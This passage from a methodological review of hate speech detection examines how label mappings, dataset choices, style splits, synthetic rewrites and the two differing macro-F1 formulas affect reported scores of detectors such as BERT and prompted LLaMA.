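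For Davidson, Shubeli and colleagues labeled a tweet as hate if most annotators chose hate, or if most chose offensive and at least one chose hate. They dropped the remaining offensive tweets, so the non-hate class contains only tweets that most annotators called neither hateful nor offensive. A single hate vote therefore puts a tweet with an offensive majority in the hate class, but doesn't change the label of a tweet that the other annotators considered harmless. For HateXplain, they instead dropped every post with an offensive majority and counted posts without any majority as non-hate.

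Merging offensive tweets with hateful ones in Davidson raises the share of hate from 5% to 83%. Shubeli and colleagues' rule gives 53% in the test set. Zhang and colleagues dropped all the offensive tweets, which cut the dataset from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. About a quarter of the remaining tweets are hateful.

An invented dataset shows how merging labels affects scores. Three annotators label each of 1,000 posts as hate, offensive or neither. Two detectors each flag some of the posts, and their outputs stay fixed. One responds mainly to attacks on groups and the other mainly to swearing.

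| Majority label | Posts | Flagged by the group-attack detector | Flagged by the swearing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Offensive, with one vote for hate | 150 | 90 | 120 |
| Offensive, with no vote for hate | 350 | 105 | 280 |
| Neither | 400 | 20 | 40 |

Applying the three rules to the same posts and the same flags gives these results:

| Label mapping | Posts kept | Prevalence | Group-attack detector: hate-class F1 | Group-attack detector: macro-F1 | Swearing detector: macro-F1 |
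|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive merged into hate | 1,000 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Only hate counts as hate | 1,000 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Offensive kept as hate with one hate vote, otherwise dropped | 650 | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If only the hate label counts, the group-attack detector finds 80 of the 100 hateful posts but also flags 215 others, so its precision is 80 / 295 = 0.27. After merging, 275 of the same 295 flags count as correct, but the detector misses 325 of the 600 posts now labeled hateful. The detector scores best under the mixed rule, which removes 350 posts that are hard to label.

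The ranking of the detectors also changes. The swearing detector scores much higher than the other detector after merging, much lower when only hate counts, and the same under the mixed rule. A paper that reported only one mapping could name either detector as the better one, depending on the mapping it used.

Prevalence explains only part of this. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for hate and the recall for non-hate, does not depend on how common hate is. For the group-attack detector, it is still 0.704 after merging, 0.781 when only hate counts, and 0.815 under the mixed rule, because each mapping puts different posts in the two classes. ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence either, but it can change for the same reason.

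Two published results on HateXplain may differ partly because the studies handled its labels differently. Shubeli and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 0.877 for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they asked directly whether posts were hateful. Girón and colleagues report 0.562 for a LLaMA model of the same size. Their model was a later version, compressed to save memory, and its prompt contained no example posts. These differences could account for some of the gap, but none of the eight models they tested, the largest with 27 billion parameters, scored above 0.662 when asked directly. Shubeli and colleagues had removed the offensive posts, which lie between the hateful and normal classes and are the hardest to rank. Girón and colleagues merged the three labels into two but did not specify, in their description of the data, where the offensive posts went.

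### Six transfers among Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain

Shubeli and colleagues also adapted each of their BERT models to the other two datasets by giving it unlabelled posts from the new dataset and trying several ways of labelling them. The results depended heavily on whose labels the model learned.

Training BERT on its own confident predictions for the posts lowered its mean ROC AUC over the six transfers from 0.672 to 0.647. The researchers also trained BERT on LLaMA's answers, a procedure known as distillation, using only the posts for which LLaMA gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 0.85. This raised BERT's mean to 0.861, close to LLaMA's own 0.874.

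The hybrid method added human labels from the new dataset in batches of 200, replacing LLaMA's label on any post that had both. One of several ways tried for choosing the posts was to pick those on which BERT and LLaMA disagreed most.

| Trained on | Adapted to and tested on | BERT without adaptation | Prompted LLaMA | BERT with LLaMA's labels | Best hybrid, 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
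| HatEval | Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| Davidson | HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| HatEval | HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.899 |
| Davidson | HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain | HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| **Mean** | | **0.672** | **0.874** | **0.861** | **0.914** |

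The hybrid method needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the transfer, to overtake the best method that used none. Its mean of 0.914 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best variant for each transfer by its test score. The best single variant averaged 0.906. LLaMA's labels helped mainly when human labels were scarce. With randomly chosen posts, they raised the mean by 0.100 at 200 human labels but by only 0.008 at 2,000.

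The very high scores on Davidson are due in large part to the label mapping. The majority label was "offensive" for 69.8% of the tweets in the hate class, while the non-hate class had no offensive tweets, so separating the two classes is close to separating offensive tweets from harmless ones. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that their Davidson results partly measure the detection of offensive language. LLaMA's score of 0.945 on Davidson is therefore not evidence that it can distinguish hate from other offensive language.

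The HatEval scores have a different problem, because the researchers took all the tweets for their main results from the training release. They did this to avoid the mismatch between the official training and test releases, which Atapattu and colleagues had described in 2020. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 5,000 for adaptation and 2,000 for testing. On that split, hybrid BERT beat LLaMA by 7 points in both transfers, its largest gain on any dataset.

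On the official test tweets, the only hybrid variant tested scored 0.657 when it started from Davidson and 0.683 when it started from HateXplain, compared with 0.763 for LLaMA. It stayed behind LLaMA at every number of human labels up to 2,000. BERT had probably learned from the human labels which hashtags went with hate in the training release. A detector trained on human labels from a new dataset can learn that dataset's definition of hate, but it also learns incidental patterns in that dataset.

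Merging datasets can improve a detector even when their labels conflict. In a supplementary test, Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on two of the datasets together and tested it on the third. The mean ROC AUC was 0.731, and on every test dataset, training on the merged pair scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher than training on the better of the two alone. When they cut the merged data to the size of the largest single source, the mean was still 0.725. This comes close to the direct test that the earlier pooling studies lacked, because it leaves out the test dataset and limits the number of posts. The smaller sources still had fewer posts than the merged set, though. In these three datasets, the benefit of more variety seems to have outweighed the harm from conflicting labels. However, the mapping had already removed much of that conflict by dropping about 16,000 offensive tweets from Davidson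 alone.

### Model error or a different definition

LLaMA's confident labels contradicted the human labels for 7.3% of posts in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain. Shubeli and colleagues call LLaMA's labels wrong in these cases, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict a dataset's labels. However, these figures don't show whether LLaMA misinterpreted the posts or applied a different definition of hate speech.

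For HateXplain, most of the disagreement between LLaMA and the human labels seems to come from different definitions of hate. In 99% of the disagreements, LLaMA called a post hateful and the human label was non-hate. If the posts LLaMA was confident about had the same share of hate as the test set, it must have flagged more than half of the non-hateful ones. But it still ranked HateXplain posts well, with a ROC AUC of 0.877, so it seems to differ from the annotators mainly in having a lower threshold for calling a post hateful.

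The prompts help explain where that line was. All ten wordings mention offensive language, and two ask only whether the text contains explicit language that someone could consider offensive or hateful. HateXplain's posts come from a keyword search, so many of its non-hateful posts would fit that description.

The word "offensive" cannot be the whole reason. Zhang and colleagues asked six automated judges a narrower question, about hatred or the promotion of violence based on race, religion and similar characteristics, and also tested them on HateXplain without its offensive posts. The four general language models found 94% to 98% of the hateful posts, but only 61% to 72% of the posts they flagged carried the hate label. Even when all six judges classified a post as hateful, the human label was non-hate about 15% of the time. Some of those labels are probably mistakes. In other cases, all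 the judges may have misclassified the post in the same way, because language models tend to have similar training data and behavior.

The HatEval results are harder to explain by a different threshold for hate. LLaMA's answers contradicted fewer labels there than in HateXplain, but its ranking of the posts was less accurate, at 0.799, so it must differ from the annotators on which posts are more hateful. One cause could be the scope of the labels. HatEval is restricted to hate against women and immigrants, but none of the ten prompts mentions this, and one is specifically about sexual orientation. LLaMA may also make more mistakes on these tweets, and the published figures don't separate the two possible causes.

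Definitions also seem to affect results on Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset whose annotations yield a continuous severity score. Researchers choose a cut-off above which a comment counts as hate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2025, had the highest F1 of any detector on HateXplain, 0.875, and the lowest on Measuring Hate Speech, 0.480. Detoxify, a much smaller and older classifier built to detect toxic comments in general, scored 0.718 on Measuring Hate Speech. The cut-off probably defines a class that is closer to toxicity than to what Gemini classifies as hate, since Gemini is unlikely to be worse than Detoxify at understanding the comments.

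### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to report results under several label mappings. This requires no new labels, and no new training if the detector stays fixed, and it shows whether a conclusion depends on how offensive posts are treated. If one detector beats another under all the mappings, that ranking holds whichever of them is right. But researchers can only regroup the labels that exist. HatEval has no separate class for offensive tweets, and AbuseEval has no hate label. Regrouping also doesn't change the instructions that annotators followed, so the hate classes of Davidson and HateXplain would still mean different things under any mapping.

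Relabelling addresses that problem. A researcher could draw a few hundred posts from each dataset, have one group of annotators label all of them under one written definition, and score the detector against both the old and the new labels. The posts and the detector's outputs don't change, so any difference between the two scores comes from the labels. Once the datasets have the same proportion of hateful posts, any drop that remains under the new labels comes from the posts.

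This is slow and costs money, and the new labels are not necessarily better. If annotators agree as little as they did in Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation, each post would need several annotators, and a different group might well produce different labels. A few hundred posts may also contain very few examples of the rarer kinds of hate.

Girón and colleagues replaced the question of whether a text is hate speech with ten yes-or-no questions. These include whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, calls for their exclusion or threatens them, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. A language model answers each question separately, using a short explanation and a few examples, and never sees the final label. The ten answers go into a small decision tree, which the researchers train on the source dataset to learn which combinations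 its annotators treated as hate. To apply a new definition, one could keep the answers and retrain only the tree, which takes almost no time.

They trained on one of three datasets (Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain, or posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront) and tested each version on the other two and on two more test sets. The table gives the mean ROC AUC across their eight language models, alongside results for the same models with ordinary fine-tuning.

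| Trained on | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The checklist's score drops less on other datasets, mainly because it is lower on the training dataset to begin with. The ordinary fine-tuned model had the higher average on other datasets in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and training set, and the checklist did in the other 8. The checklist did worst with the smallest LLaMA model and the compressed 8-billion-parameter one. Without those two models, the checklist would have the higher average on other datasets after training on HateXplain or Stormfront, but not after training on Measuring Hate Speech.

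Girón and colleagues emphasise relative AUC, the score on another dataset as a percentage of the score on the model's own dataset. This percentage can be high because the model did poorly on its own dataset. One of their fine-tuned encoders, DeBERTa, had a ROC AUC of 0.149 on its own dataset, HateXplain, which is far worse than guessing. It averaged 0.288 on the other datasets, so its relative AUC was 194%, the highest in the study.

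The checklist did clearly better than asking the same models directly whether a text was hate speech. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, ROC AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain and from 0.815 to 0.921 on Stormfront. The comparison is not quite even, because the direct question came without examples or a tree trained on human labels. Asking ten questions also takes ten model calls per post.

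Splitting the question into ten smaller ones leaves much of the disagreement over definitions in place. In one example, the model counted the word "lunatics" as a slur. Girón and colleagues present a handful of disputed posts as evidence that the checklist resists bad labels. One contains a racial slur and calls the people it describes dirty. Annotators labeled it non-hate, which Girón and colleagues consider a clear mistake. But the spelling and grammar are typical of African American English, where that form of the word can mean "people", so the annotators may have been right. The decision tree's confidence was also low for all five posts in their table, between 0.51 and 0.60.

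A simpler idea is to put the dataset's own definition into the prompt. Girón and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, which found that adding or removing parts of a definition can substantially change a language model's predictions. For HatEval, one could at least tell the model that only hate against women and immigrants counts. But annotators may not have followed their guidelines consistently. Such a prompt also doesn't directly help a fine-tuned encoder like BERT, which takes no instructions and learns the definition from labelled posts.

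Some human labels from the new dataset can fill that gap. When Shubeli and colleagues chose posts on which BERT and LLaMA disagreed, the human label contradicted LLaMA's on 39.7% of them, compared with 25.5% of randomly chosen posts. A small labelling budget can therefore go mostly to posts where the definitions conflict. However, a detector adapted in this way is no longer a source-only model. Its score shows how quickly it can learn a new definition, but gives little indication of how well it would do without labels from the new dataset.

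Researchers can also keep annotators' disagreement instead of resolving it by vote. A post that one of three annotators called hateful could be labeled 1/3, and a detector would be rated on how close its score came to that value. If a single performance measure is necessary, reporting it separately for unanimous and contested posts would already be informative. Shubeli and colleagues cite two studies showing that disagreement over abusive language can reflect legitimate differences in interpretation as well as carelessness. Their mixed rule for Davidson makes some use of the individual votes but still converts them into two fixed classes. Keeping the disagreement requires dataset builders to publish each vote, and three votes give only a rough idea of how a larger population would judge a post. Platforms also still have to decide whether to remove a post, whatever fraction of people object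 to it.

The main objection to adopting one definition of hate speech and relabeling every dataset is that the definitions often differ on purpose. A court that punishes incitement has good reasons to use a narrower definition than a forum for teenagers, and a policy that protects only vulnerable groups reflects a different view of harm from one that protects everybody. Girón and colleagues declined to write a fixed rule into their checklist partly because it would impose one norm on datasets built around others. Shubeli and colleagues warn against treating benchmark labels as universal definitions of hate, and call for a policy review in each community before anyone deploys a detector there.

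The objection is convincing for moderation, but a test of generalisation doesn't need a universal definition. It only needs all the data in a comparison to be labelled under the same definition, stated clearly enough for others to apply. A researcher who cares about two policies can label the sample twice, once under each.

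## How tests on an unseen style of hate are designed

Leave-one-style-out testing, which most published studies call "cross-style" evaluation, is meant to show whether a detector performs poorly on a particular way of expressing hate. A low score on a held-out dataset does not show this, because datasets differ in many other ways. Researchers assign a style to every hateful post, train a detector without one of the styles, test it on the style they removed, and repeat this for each style.

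The held-out style has to stay out of tuning as well as training. Developers use validation posts to decide when to stop training and where to set the decision threshold. If the held-out style is implicit hate and the validation posts include it, a developer can lower the threshold until the detector catches it. The test then no longer shows how the detector would handle a style nobody had prepared for.

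A detector can be trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, or the reverse. The first test resembles what happens on a platform that collected its training data through keyword searches and whose users have since learned to avoid slurs. The reverse test may be harder than it sounds, because a detector trained only on insinuation may never have seen a slur labeled as hate. Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on CADET, a detector they designed to ignore style.

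The Implicit Hate Corpus allows a finer test because three trained research assistants sorted its implicit tweets into six main categories. A full rotation would train six detectors, each with one category held out. ElSherief and colleagues reported how often a BERT model trained on all six categories missed each one. They did not run the rotation, but these miss rates are a useful reference for anyone who does.

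| Category | What the tweets do | Tweets | Share added later | Missed by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Praise hate groups or flaunt in-group power | 1,269 | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Cast the majority as the real victims | 1,538 | 5% | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group to crime, terrorism and so on | 1,133 | 9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Imply that a group is worth less | 863 | 72% | 12.3% |
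| Irony | Attack through sarcasm or humour | 797 | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Call for a group to lose rights or safety | 666 | 91% | 5.5% |

The last three categories were rare at first, with only 57 tweets for threats. ElSherief and colleagues added tweets selected by a BERT classifier and posts from two other datasets, which the same assistants labelled. BERT missed these categories least, but this doesn't show that threats and irony are easy to detect. ElSherief and colleagues warn that tweets chosen by a classifier may be easier than average, and that posts from other datasets may contain patterns that make them easy to identify. Holding out "threats" would therefore also hold out an unusual mix of sources.

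The categories also overlap. A tweet that complains about privileges for minorities may also rely on a stereotype, but it gets only one label. Removing the stereotype category would leave many stereotypes in the training data under other labels, so the held-out style would not be entirely unseen. Agreement among the assistants was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.61 in one check and 0.55 in a later one.

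### Where the non-hateful posts go

Holding out a category is simpler in some neighbouring tasks, because a category can contain examples of both classes. *LOKI* (2025) describes a system that looks for scam websites through the search queries that lead to them. Its developers trained it on four categories of query, such as shopping and fashion, tested it on a fifth, and rotated through all five. Searches about fashion can lead to scams, but they can also be harmless.

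Zhao and colleagues' formal definition gives every post a style, which indicates whether it conveys hate explicitly or implicitly. But non-hateful posts convey no hate, and Zhao and colleagues do not specify how they divided these posts between the two styles, a choice that can completely change the result.

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 explicitly hateful posts, 1,000 implicitly hateful posts and 2,000 non-hateful posts. Of the non-hateful posts, 1,000 are about everyday matters, 500 contain swearing, and 500 mention a group neutrally. A researcher wants to train on explicit hate and test on implicit hate, and tries three ways of dividing the non-hateful posts.

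| Non-hateful posts | Training set | Test set | Implicit hate found | Non-hateful posts flagged | Hate-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly at random | 1,000 explicit, 1,000 non-hateful | 1,000 implicit, 1,000 non-hateful | 40% | 16% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Nearly all on the implicit side | 1,000 explicit, 50 non-hateful | 1,000 implicit, 1,950 non-hateful | 99% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
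| Matched | 500 explicit, 250 swearing, 250 neutral mentions | 500 implicit, 250 swearing, 250 neutral mentions | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The hate-class F1 is almost the same in all three rows, but the detectors behave very differently. In the second row, 95% of the training posts are hateful, so the detector learns to flag nearly everything. It therefore finds almost all the implicit hate, but also flags 1,850 harmless posts. This result is weak evidence about whether explicit hate is useful training data for detecting implicit hate.

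The same division causes the opposite problem in the reverse test. The test set has 1,000 explicit hateful posts and 50 non-hateful ones, so a detector that labels every post hateful gets a hate-class F1 of 0.98. A detector that finds only half of the hateful posts has a precision of at least 0.91, even if it flags every non-hateful post.

An even split avoids both problems, but half of its non-hateful posts are about everyday matters and hardly test the detector. Suppose the detector in the first row flags 2% of the everyday posts, 40% of the swearing and 20% of the neutral mentions, or 16% of all the non-hateful posts. On the matched test set, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.60 to 0.54. The detector trained on matched posts does better on that set, with 0.58, although its score in the table is lower.

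The training and test sets should each contain both kinds of harmless post, swearing and neutral mentions of groups, as in the table. If the swearing appears only with the explicit hate in training, and the neutral mentions only with the implicit hate in the test, then the hateful training posts mention groups and the harmless ones mostly don't. A detector could learn to flag any mention of a group, which would catch a lot of the implicit hate in the test but also flag many of the neutral mentions.

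Several existing collections contain matched posts. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes ToxiGen as a set of about 274,000 machine-generated statements, toxic and benign, about the same 13 minority groups. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues selected up to 1,000 hateful machine-written posts for each of 34 groups, and an equal number of non-hateful ones. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) divides harmless comments by whether they contain offensive terms and reports how often GPT-4o, a large commercial model, wrongly flags comments in each set.

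Separate rates are also the best way to present a leave-one-style-out result. Recall on the held-out style does not depend on which harmless posts are in the test set, although it does depend on those in the training set. False alarm rates for swearing and neutral mentions show how often the detector wrongly flags these harmless posts at that level of recall. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests detectors against the rules of a content policy, similarly reports failures on hateful and non-hateful examples separately for each rule.

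### Human labels and word lists

Researchers can get style labels from annotators or from a list of slurs. Human annotation fits the definition of implicit hate more closely, because that definition depends on what a reader has to infer, but it is expensive and not very consistent. Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. Trained assistants then reviewed the 4,909 tweets that a majority had labelled implicit hate and rejected about 15% as not hateful. Crowdworkers also could not reliably sort tweets into finer categories, with agreement below 30% in trial batches.

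Sorting posts with a word list takes little effort and gives the same result whoever does it. Zhao and colleagues used human style labels for three of their datasets, but divided DynaHate by whether a post contained overt slurs and epithets. Under such a rule, a post is "implicit" if it contains no listed word. A post that calls an ethnic group stupid would count as implicit, and so would a slur with a letter replaced by a number, unless the list includes that spelling. An insinuation that contains a listed word would count as explicit.

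The Implicit Hate Corpus shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. ElSherief and colleagues had filtered out tweets with listed words, but crowdworkers still marked 933 of the remaining tweets as explicit hate, 16% of all the hate they found. The same word lists would have labelled all 933 as implicit.

Even when a dataset has human labels, the reported share of implicit hate can be based on a word count. Zhao and colleagues describe 96.8% of the corpus's hateful tweets as implicit, but the share is about 87% according to the human labels (6,346 implicit tweets and 933 explicit ones). The 96.8% probably comes from a count of expletives, because ElSherief and colleagues report in their overview that 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain one, and the two percentages add up to exactly 100.

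Splitting by word list also makes the test harder, because every hateful training post contains a listed word and no hateful test post does. The most useful clue in training is therefore always missing from the test. If researchers apply the same list to the non-hateful posts, nearly all of them end up in the implicit group, which produces the lopsided division in the second row of the invented example. A split by word list can still show whether a detector does better than a keyword filter, but not whether it recognizes insinuation, because many of the test posts contain none.

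### Keeping the group, topic and platform fixed

Explicit and implicit posts often differ in more than style. If the explicit posts in a dataset mostly attack women and the implicit ones mostly attack immigrants, a detector trained on the explicit posts is then tested on a new target group as well as a new style. The same problem arises if the two styles come from different platforms.

Bourgeade and colleagues showed in 2023 how much the topic of the training data matters when the style of the test posts stays the same. They trained T5, a small text-generating model, on several datasets and tested it on 6,196 implicitly hateful tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, sorted by targeted group. After training on an older collection of racist tweets, the model found 40% of the hate against Muslims, but only 1% of the hate against immigrants and 2% of the hate against Black people. After training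 on the part of HatEval about immigrants, it found 70%, 67% and 52% respectively. If they had tested only the first model, and only on hate against immigrants, they might have concluded that it could not recognise implicit hate at all. Every test tweet was hateful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many harmless tweets the better model would flag.

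The simplest control is to sample so that each style has the same mix of groups, topics and platforms. A researcher could, for example, take 200 explicit and 200 implicit posts about each of five groups, all from one platform and labelled under the same instructions. Researchers can quickly run out of suitable posts, though. Bourgeade and colleagues' test had only 58 implicit tweets about gender and 87 about LGBTQIA+ people.

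A reference detector trained on the held-out style, with the same non-hateful posts, is useful here too. If it also does poorly, the style is hard to detect even with training. Testing the source-only detector on new posts in the style it was trained on can also rule out poor training data as the cause of a low score, as Züfle and colleagues did for their hard splits.

Researchers can also use the same sentences for every group, changing only the group named. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the large language model GLM flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the groups appeared in the same sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, so much of the original gap came from the wording of the statements in the original test. Differences between groups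 in how much hate the models missed mostly remained.

### Rewriting the same message

A more direct way to isolate style is to rewrite a hateful post in another style and compare the detector's outputs on the two versions. The targeted group and the message stay the same, so any difference in output should come from the style.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 explicit hateful tweets as implicit ones. They instructed it to keep the targeted group and the core message, and not to soften the prejudice. People then compared each rewrite with the original and kept 375 of the rewrites. The researchers trained each detector only on explicit hate and tested it on these rewrites.

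Discarding 625 of 1,000 rewrites makes the remaining ones more faithful but less representative. Some messages are probably easier to turn into insinuation than others, and a crude stereotype may keep its meaning when rewritten better than a bare insult, which has little content beyond the slur. A study should therefore also report the detector's score on the originals of the rewrites it kept. Otherwise, a low score on the rewrites could mean that the original messages were already hard to detect.

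Rewriting also changes more than the style. In the example in Zhao and colleagues' prompt, a blunt eight-word sentence becomes two polished sentences totalling 27 words. A detector that failed on the rewrite might be reacting to its length or formal tone. Text from language models also has recognisable patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that posts about the same group from different models partly formed separate clusters, and human judges took only 59% of the machine-written samples for human writing. Using several models to rewrite posts would at least make the result depend less on any one model's patterns.

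Non-hateful posts need to be rewritten by GPT-4 too, because otherwise a detector can do well by flagging anything that sounds like GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues produced a set of non-hateful rewrites to check for this, but left it out of the scores. A stronger test would include such rewrites and report how many of them each detector flagged.

*PEACE 2.0* (2026), a tool for analysing hate speech, can make smaller edits that are meant to preserve a post's implicit hateful meaning. It can replace names or adjectives, insert or delete words, and translate the post into another language and back. These edits test whether a detector depends on exact wording. They don't test an unseen style, because a post that insinuates something still does so after an adjective is replaced.

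### Recombining known parts

Researchers can also build posts from parts, so that they know which combinations a detector has encountered. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, did this to test whether detectors recognise a familiar insult when it is aimed at an unfamiliar group. In real posts, for instance, comparisons with terrorists often target Muslims, so a detector may learn to associate the two and miss the same comparison when it targets another group.

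They started with PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators had marked the parts of each post, such as the group it attacks, a threat, or a dehumanising comparison. They then built a training set called U-PLEAD in three steps:

1. They grouped similar phrases, then selected 40 groups of targets and hateful organisations or ideologies and 20 groups of phrases for each of the other parts.
2. A set of rules combined the parts so that each target occurred equally often with each insult or threat, and each part equally often in every class. This produced 384,800 outlines, many of them deliberately implausible.
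3. One language model turned the outlines into posts and a second made them more fluent, which left 364,261 posts.

The TARGET test set has eight tests with over 1,000 posts each. Some tests combine a new target with familiar insults, some combine a familiar target with new insults, and others use new targets and new insults. In two of the tests, every post is non-hateful because it rejects the hateful view it mentions. Each post belongs to one of five classes: derogation, dehumanising comparison, threat, support for hate crimes, or not hateful.

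Calabrese and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, once on PLEAD alone and once with U-PLEAD posts replacing three quarters of the training data. Replacing the data raised the average micro-F1 over the eight tests from 46–47% to 49–50%. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each post has exactly one class. The models trained on PLEAD alone had scored above 75% on PLEAD's own test posts, so the balanced data recovered only a small part of the drop on new combinations.

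Errors in the synthetic labels account for some of that difference. A domain expert inspected 100 posts from each test and found that 76.25% had the correct class label. Even a perfect detector would therefore score only about 76%, which is still far above 50%.

Training on the balanced data also lowered some scores. Models that only predicted the class lost 12% on PLEAD's own test set, while models trained to first mark the parts of a post lost less than 2%. On the two tests with only non-hateful posts, the models that marked the parts did worse after training on U-PLEAD. They had become better at spotting hateful phrases in unfamiliar settings, so they were more likely to flag posts that mentioned such phrases to reject them.

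This experiment varied targets and phrases, but the same method would work for explicit and implicit style. Researchers could write the same claim about each group both openly and as an insinuation, train on some combinations of group and style, and test on the others. For example, a detector trained on explicit hate against women and implicit hate against immigrants could be tested on implicit hate against women. It would have seen both the group and the style in training, but not together. The results would still describe performance on constructed posts, and real insinuation often depends on shared knowledge or recent events, which are hard to reproduce in posts assembled from parts.

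### Recent results on implicit hate

Most studies of implicit hate train on one dataset with a lot of implicit hate and test on another, rather than isolating style in the ways above. They tend to reuse the same few datasets. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus, DynaHate and SBIC as the usual ones. SBIC contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, annotated for offensiveness and for what they imply about a group.

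Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT with a method that uses those implied meanings. During training, the method moves the model's representation of a hateful post closer to that of a plain statement of what the post implies, and further from that of a similar post with the opposite label. The table gives mean macro-F1 over four random seeds.

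| Trained on | Method | Tested on Implicit Hate Corpus | Tested on SBIC | Tested on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.533 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | With implied statements | 0.783 | 0.614 | 0.592 |
| SBIC | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.597 | 0.837 | 0.603 |
| SBIC | With implied statements | 0.618 | 0.841 | 0.620 |

The method raised scores on other datasets by 2 to 6 points, but those scores were still about 17 to 22 points below the scores on the model's own dataset. When BERT was trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested on SBIC, an earlier method scored higher, at 0.652. Muhamad and Sari call their method's gains over strong alternatives modest and inconsistent.

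These drops can't be attributed to style alone. Muhamad and Sari counted SBIC's offensive posts as hate, and 53% of its posts are in the hate class, compared with 29% in their version of the Implicit Hate Corpus. The posts also differ in form. ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31% of SBIC's posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke.

Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether a detector missed hate or flagged harmless posts, and both problems are common. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports recall separately for hateful and non-hateful posts for six targeted groups. Language models given ordinary prompts found only 42% to 59% of the hateful posts, while the paper's own system, which uses several cooperating models, found 75% on average.

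False alarms often involve harmless posts about the same subjects as implicit hate. In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues found that their BERT model flagged too many tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black", and tended to confuse any discussion of diversity with white grievance. Muhamad and Sari found a related problem in their trained model, which placed an attack on immigrants close to a post condemning slurs.

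Newer detectors still make such mistakes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that the language model MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts (about 16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation but still gave the quoted words as a reason to flag the post. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so a test that only compared groups would not have revealed them.

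*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a much more extreme case, involving machine-written posts about gay people. Google's Perspective tool correctly flagged 87 hateful posts but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless posts began by calling gay people awesome. The original HateBench study did not find such a large problem for this group, so the result needs replication on human-written posts.

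## How macro-F1 works and what can raise it without better detection

Many of the results so far are macro-F1 scores. A higher macro-F1 can mean that a detector is better at telling hateful posts from others. It can also mean that the researchers used a different formula, tested on a dataset with a different share of hateful posts, or moved the decision threshold.

### Two formulas with the same name

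Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name for two calculations:

- **Average of the class F1 scores.** This is the plain average defined earlier.
- **F1 of the averages.** Compute the mean precision P and the mean recall R of the two classes, then combine them as 2PR / (P + R).

In the first formula, a class gets a low F1 if either its precision or its recall is low. The second formula averages precision and recall across classes first, so high precision in one class can make up for low precision in the other. Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first. The scores are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and in a two-class task they can differ by up to 0.5.

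One of their examples comes close to that limit. Put in terms of hate speech, the example is a detector that flags all 100 hateful posts in a test set and 10,000 of the 10,100 harmless ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate class | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Non-hate class | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

The first formula gives 0.0196, which suits a detector that is wrong about 98% of the posts. The second gives 0.505.

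The gap is usually much smaller. For the worked example at the start, with 60 hits and 90 false alarms, the two formulas give 0.703 and 0.711. The gap grows when a detector flags far too many posts or far too few. This can easily happen on a held-out dataset if the threshold was right only for the source dataset.

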